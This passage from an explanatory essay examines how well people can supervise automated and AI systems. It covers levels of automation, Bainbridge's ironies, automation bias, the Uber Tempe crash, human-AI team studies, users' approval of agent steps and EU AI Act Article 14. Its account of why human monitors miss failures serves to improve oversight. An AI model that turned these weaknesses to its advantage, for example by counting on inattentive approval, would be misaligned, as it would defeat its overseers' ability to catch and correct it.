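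Rejecting a device because of the responsibility gap can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a task kills 100 people a year when people do it, and someone is to blame for 60 of those deaths. A device would reduce the total to 20, all of them blameless. Refusing the device would mean 80 more deaths a year so that someone could be blamed for 60. Sparrow could reply that war is different, because soldiers owe their enemies more than a low accident rate. But even in war, his premise that someone must answer for every death is hard to maintain, since an ordinary shell sometimes kills people through a hidden flaw in its fuse that is nobody's fault.

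This reply does not work for most landmines. Civilians make up more of their victims than any reasonable standard would allow, and the people who laid the mines knew this, so someone is usually to blame and there is no gap to tolerate. Self-destructing mines are a harder case. If an army scatters 10,000 of them and they just meet the 1996 standard, ten may still work after 120 days. If one of the ten injures a farmer and the soldiers followed every other rule too, perhaps nobody is to blame. A faulty timer can therefore create a responsibility gap without any machine learning. The countries in the Mine Ban Convention decided that even this risk was too high.

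Such a standard is harder to apply to a device that learns. A manufacturer can test a batch of timers to find out whether one in a thousand fails, and the next batch from the same production line will probably be similar. If a weapon revises its own rule after the test, the measured failure rate may no longer hold. The US directive's requirement for new tests helps only if the army notices that the rule has changed.

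## Whether a person who watches the device controls it

Many of these safeguards rely on somebody noticing that a device is going wrong. The ICRC wants a person to supervise the autonomous weapons it would permit, Article 22 provides for human intervention, and the owner of KitchenAid's kettle has to stay beside it in the mountains. Supervision means watching or approving a device's actions, with the power to stop them. That power is of little use if the machine finishes before anyone realises they should stop it, as Wiener feared. A supervisor also has to know what to do and be willing to overrule a device that is usually right.

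### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out the best-known scale of how a person and a computer can share a task. In simplified form, its levels are:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
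3. It works out the options and suggests one.
4. It selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. It does the whole job, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
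10. Its program also determines whether to do the job at all.

A kettle's switch is at about level 7, because the lever clicks over as the power goes off. An insulin pump that revises its own doses is at level 7 or 8, depending on whether it displays each dose or the user has to look it up. The scale places the kettle's metal disc close to a device that learns because it measures only the person's part in each action, not who wrote the rule.

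Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree.

| Stage | Kettle | Adaptive insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic: steam reaches the disc | Mostly automatic: a sensor measures blood sugar, but the user announces meals |
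| Analysing it | Hardly any: the disc is either hot enough or not | Automatic: software estimates this user's needs |
| Choosing an action | Automatic, with one action available | Automatic for nearly every dose |
| Acting | Automatic, once the user has switched it on | Automatic, though the user replaces the tube |

The two devices differ most at the second stage. Anyone can check a kettle by looking at the water, but a pump's user has no easy way to check its estimate of how much insulin she needs.

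The three authors advised caution about automating the choice of action where mistakes have serious consequences, except where a person would have no time to respond. Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter jet out of a dive, fits that exception.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested different ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer, with 30 participants. Automating the last stage, carrying out the actions, helped most while the automation worked. But when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were slower to recover.

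### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why this might happen. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants whose operators watched automatic controls and took over in abnormal conditions. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable. They leave the operators whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is often the hardest part.
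2. Taking over requires a practised hand, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Years of watching can turn the first kind into the second.
3. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but somebody who has to take over suddenly has no such time.
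4. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less.
5. If they only have to watch, they face long periods in which almost nothing happens. Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention in these conditions for more than about half an hour.
6. If the owner installed the computer because it decides better than people do, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

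An automatic alarm can monitor the device, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training.

She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. For example, an insulin pump might keep raising the dose after its tube has come loose.

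The operators Bainbridge described had responsibility but little to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) also treated this combination as typical of such jobs. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Later evidence supports her argument about cognitive skills more than her argument about manual skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display.

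A more recent example comes from four Polish centres that began using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations done without the AI. The share of these in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

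Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too absolute. Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals after the first half-hour, but they still caught most of them.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews experiments on how people watch and use automation and discusses two related problems. Complacency means checking a device too little and so missing its failures. Automation bias means relying on a device's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

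In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the misses are better explained by the competing tasks than by laziness. Someone with three things to do will reasonably check less often on the one that seems to need the least attention.

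Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) demonstrated automation bias in students who monitored a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of certain events, while students whose aid failed to flag those events responded to only 59%. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though other gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

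Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts too. Simple practice did not cure the complacency, instructions did not prevent the bias, and teams were as prone to the bias as individuals.

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a similar result with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a course on using AI and could consult a language model's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

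People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone supervising a very reliable device is likewise watching for failures that rarely happen.

### The Tempe crash

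On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental driving software was controlling a Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

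| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software reclassifies her several times, discards its record of her movement each time, and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency but holds back for a second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
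| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Vasquez was looking down for most of those seconds, towards where she had put her phone, Bus & Motorcoach News reported from the investigation. According to the NTSB, she had been driving for about 19 minutes, so the crash came well within Bainbridge's half-hour. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and they gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

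Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigators, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's software made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds earlier. Uber therefore relied on one person's attention in place of at least two technical protections it could have had.

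Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber criminally. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they only partly control. The description fairly reflects Uber's part in the crash, although Vasquez had also neglected her only task.

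### What people add to a computer's decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI proposed. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update, covered 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. The table gives the average differences, expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread.

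| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Adding AI therefore improved people's work, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, the result depended partly on who was better at the task. The combination beat people working alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

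One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the computer.

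A little arithmetic shows why a good device is hard to supervise. Suppose a device makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects 8 of the 10, but also reverses 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. The number of mistakes rises from 10 to about 22. If *a* is the share of decisions the device gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, review reduces mistakes only if

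(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*.

With *c* at 80%, a reviewer helps only if they spoil less than about 0.8% of this device's correct decisions. If the device were right 73% of the time, like the AI in the hotel study, the reviewer could spoil nearly 30% and still help.

There are reasons to be cautious about the meta-analyses. Comparing a team with the better of its two members is a demanding test, because an employer may not know beforehand which one that will be. In the 2026 version, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The experiments also mostly measure average performance, so they are better evidence on whether a person should correct every decision than on whether somebody should be able to stop the device in an emergency.

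### Approving an agent's steps

A person who supervises an AI agent often starts at level 5, where the agent proposes each step and waits for permission. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of such requests, according to the company's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026). Someone who approves requests that often has little reason to read the next one closely. The figure doesn't prove that people are careless, though, because most of the requests may well be harmless.

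*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from level 5 to something like level 6, watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

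Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, and the interruptions make that plausible. But its figures don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent damage, or how many bad steps nobody noticed. On the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so part of the supervision depends on the agent's rule for when to ask.

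### Oversight that excuses a bad system

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows the requirement. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 40 policies (41 in the final version). Some ban fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the software, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

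His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. One practical reason he gives, quoted in the university news item *Green* (Hindi, 2025), is that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

His second objection is that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency might hesitate to buy software that wrongly refuses many benefit claims, but feel able to buy it if an official signs each refusal. The supplier can then say that its product only advises, the agency can say that a person decided, and the official who signed gets the blame. Nobody has to show that the software was good enough to use.

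Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify doing so and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. This would have been useful with Robodebt, where the weakness was in the method itself, so checking individual letters would not have removed it.

Green's first objection is easier to answer for some tasks than for others. His second is harder to dismiss because it applies even to a conscientious reviewer. But it can be overstated, since an official who finds the same fault in case after case may be the first to discover that the software is bad.

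### Making supervision work

Bainbridge did not think supervision was hopeless, and most of the best replies to her argument are developments of her own suggestions.

Displays can show the value a process should have beside its actual value, and machines can make their failures obvious. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explaining a computer's advice, but in 2026 the gain over people working alone was larger where the AI gave an explanation. Bainbridge suspected that the operator might understand the plant less if a display made everything easy to take in.

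Practice can restore skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where managers would not accept that, time in a simulator. Manzey and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had met failures during training checked an automated aid more carefully afterwards, although some still followed wrong advice. Real weapons are rare in luggage, so airports insert pictures of fictitious ones into the X-ray images that staff inspect. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. The fictitious weapons avoid this problem because they test the staff without making the scanner less reliable.

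Designers can also ask people to intervene less often. When Anthropic confined its programming agent to a restricted part of the computer, permission requests fell by 84% in the company's own use. Routine steps stayed within the enforced limit, so people had to consider only those that went beyond it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

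None of this helps a supervisor who has no time to act. Bainbridge thought a person could deal with a failure if the process could keep running safely for several minutes. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

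### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these measures. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or in deciding who may receive public benefits. Makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to a degree that suits the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

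- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

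For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate under the law. The experiments on teams give some reason to doubt the value of a second person, but the team members worked together, and two people who check separately may do better.

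An amending law postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 14 requires more than a signature, because it covers training, displays and the power to stop. Its weakest item concerns automation bias, since telling people about the bias has not reliably prevented it. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation might provide everything on the list and still have supervisors who miss most errors. It would not have helped with Robodebt either, because the rule used there was probably too simple for the Act to cover.

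### Decisions that a supervisor can protect

Supervision seems to work best for decisions that can wait. A benefits officer who has a day to consider a debt letter can phone the claimant's employer before it goes out and get information that the software lacks. A reviewer who sees only the software's data and conclusion can do little more than guess whether to agree. The people who recognised the false missile alarm in 1980 could also check other sources.

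Watching a device also works better when stopping it does little harm. The reviewer who turned 10 mistakes into 22 was replacing the device's decisions with his own. If he could only delay a decision for a second look, his 20 needless interventions would cause 20 delays, which may be worth accepting to catch 8 serious errors. A shopkeeper can hold back an agent's £500 refund in this way, as long as she isn't also approving every £5 one. But stopping an aircraft's automatic controls at the wrong moment can be dangerous.

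A person with an insulin pump can supervise only some of its work. She sleeps through many of its decisions, and even when awake she can't tell whether 1.3 units is the right dose. But she can eat something sweet when an alarm wakes her and see that a tube has come loose, and the pump can do neither.
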